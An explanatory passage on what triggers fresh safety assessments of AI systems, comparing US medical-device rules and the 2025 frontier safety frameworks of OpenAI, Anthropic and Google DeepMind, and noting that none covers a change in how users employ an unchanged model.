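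The trigger here is a change that the manufacturer makes to the device, which must stay within its intended use. A plan could specify that falling accuracy in a new group of patients will lead to retraining, which would tie a change in use to a response fixed in advance. But a plan could not authorise an entirely new use. If doctors start using a device for something else on their own initiative, the manufacturer's knowledge of this does not by itself give the device a new intended use under US rules.

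The agency's work on drift is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions included how people detect a decline in performance caused by changes in patients, clinical practice or data, and what should trigger a closer look. The request placed no new duty on manufacturers.

### The developers' own frameworks

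Leading developers also publish frameworks for managing severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The versions published in 2025 mostly required a new assessment when the model changed. Developers revise these frameworks often.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) comes closest to covering a change in use. It applies to new frontier models. It also applies to a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. This would include changes to the tools or access OpenAI offers. But none of the framework's examples involves users changing what they do with an unchanged model and product.

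As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new comprehensive assessment when the model had changed enough. One trigger was a model notably more capable than the last one assessed, which the policy tied to a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Another was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Neither trigger covered users taking up a new activity with an unchanged model.

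The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relied on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reached one of the levels for misuse, the company planned to review a safety case before general release and update it afterwards through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Evidence of a new kind of misuse could therefore lead the company to revise the safety case, but the framework did not set a level of use that would require a revision.

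A developer that wants a firm trigger for ordinary injuries, such as those from a wrong pesticide dose, would have to write its own.
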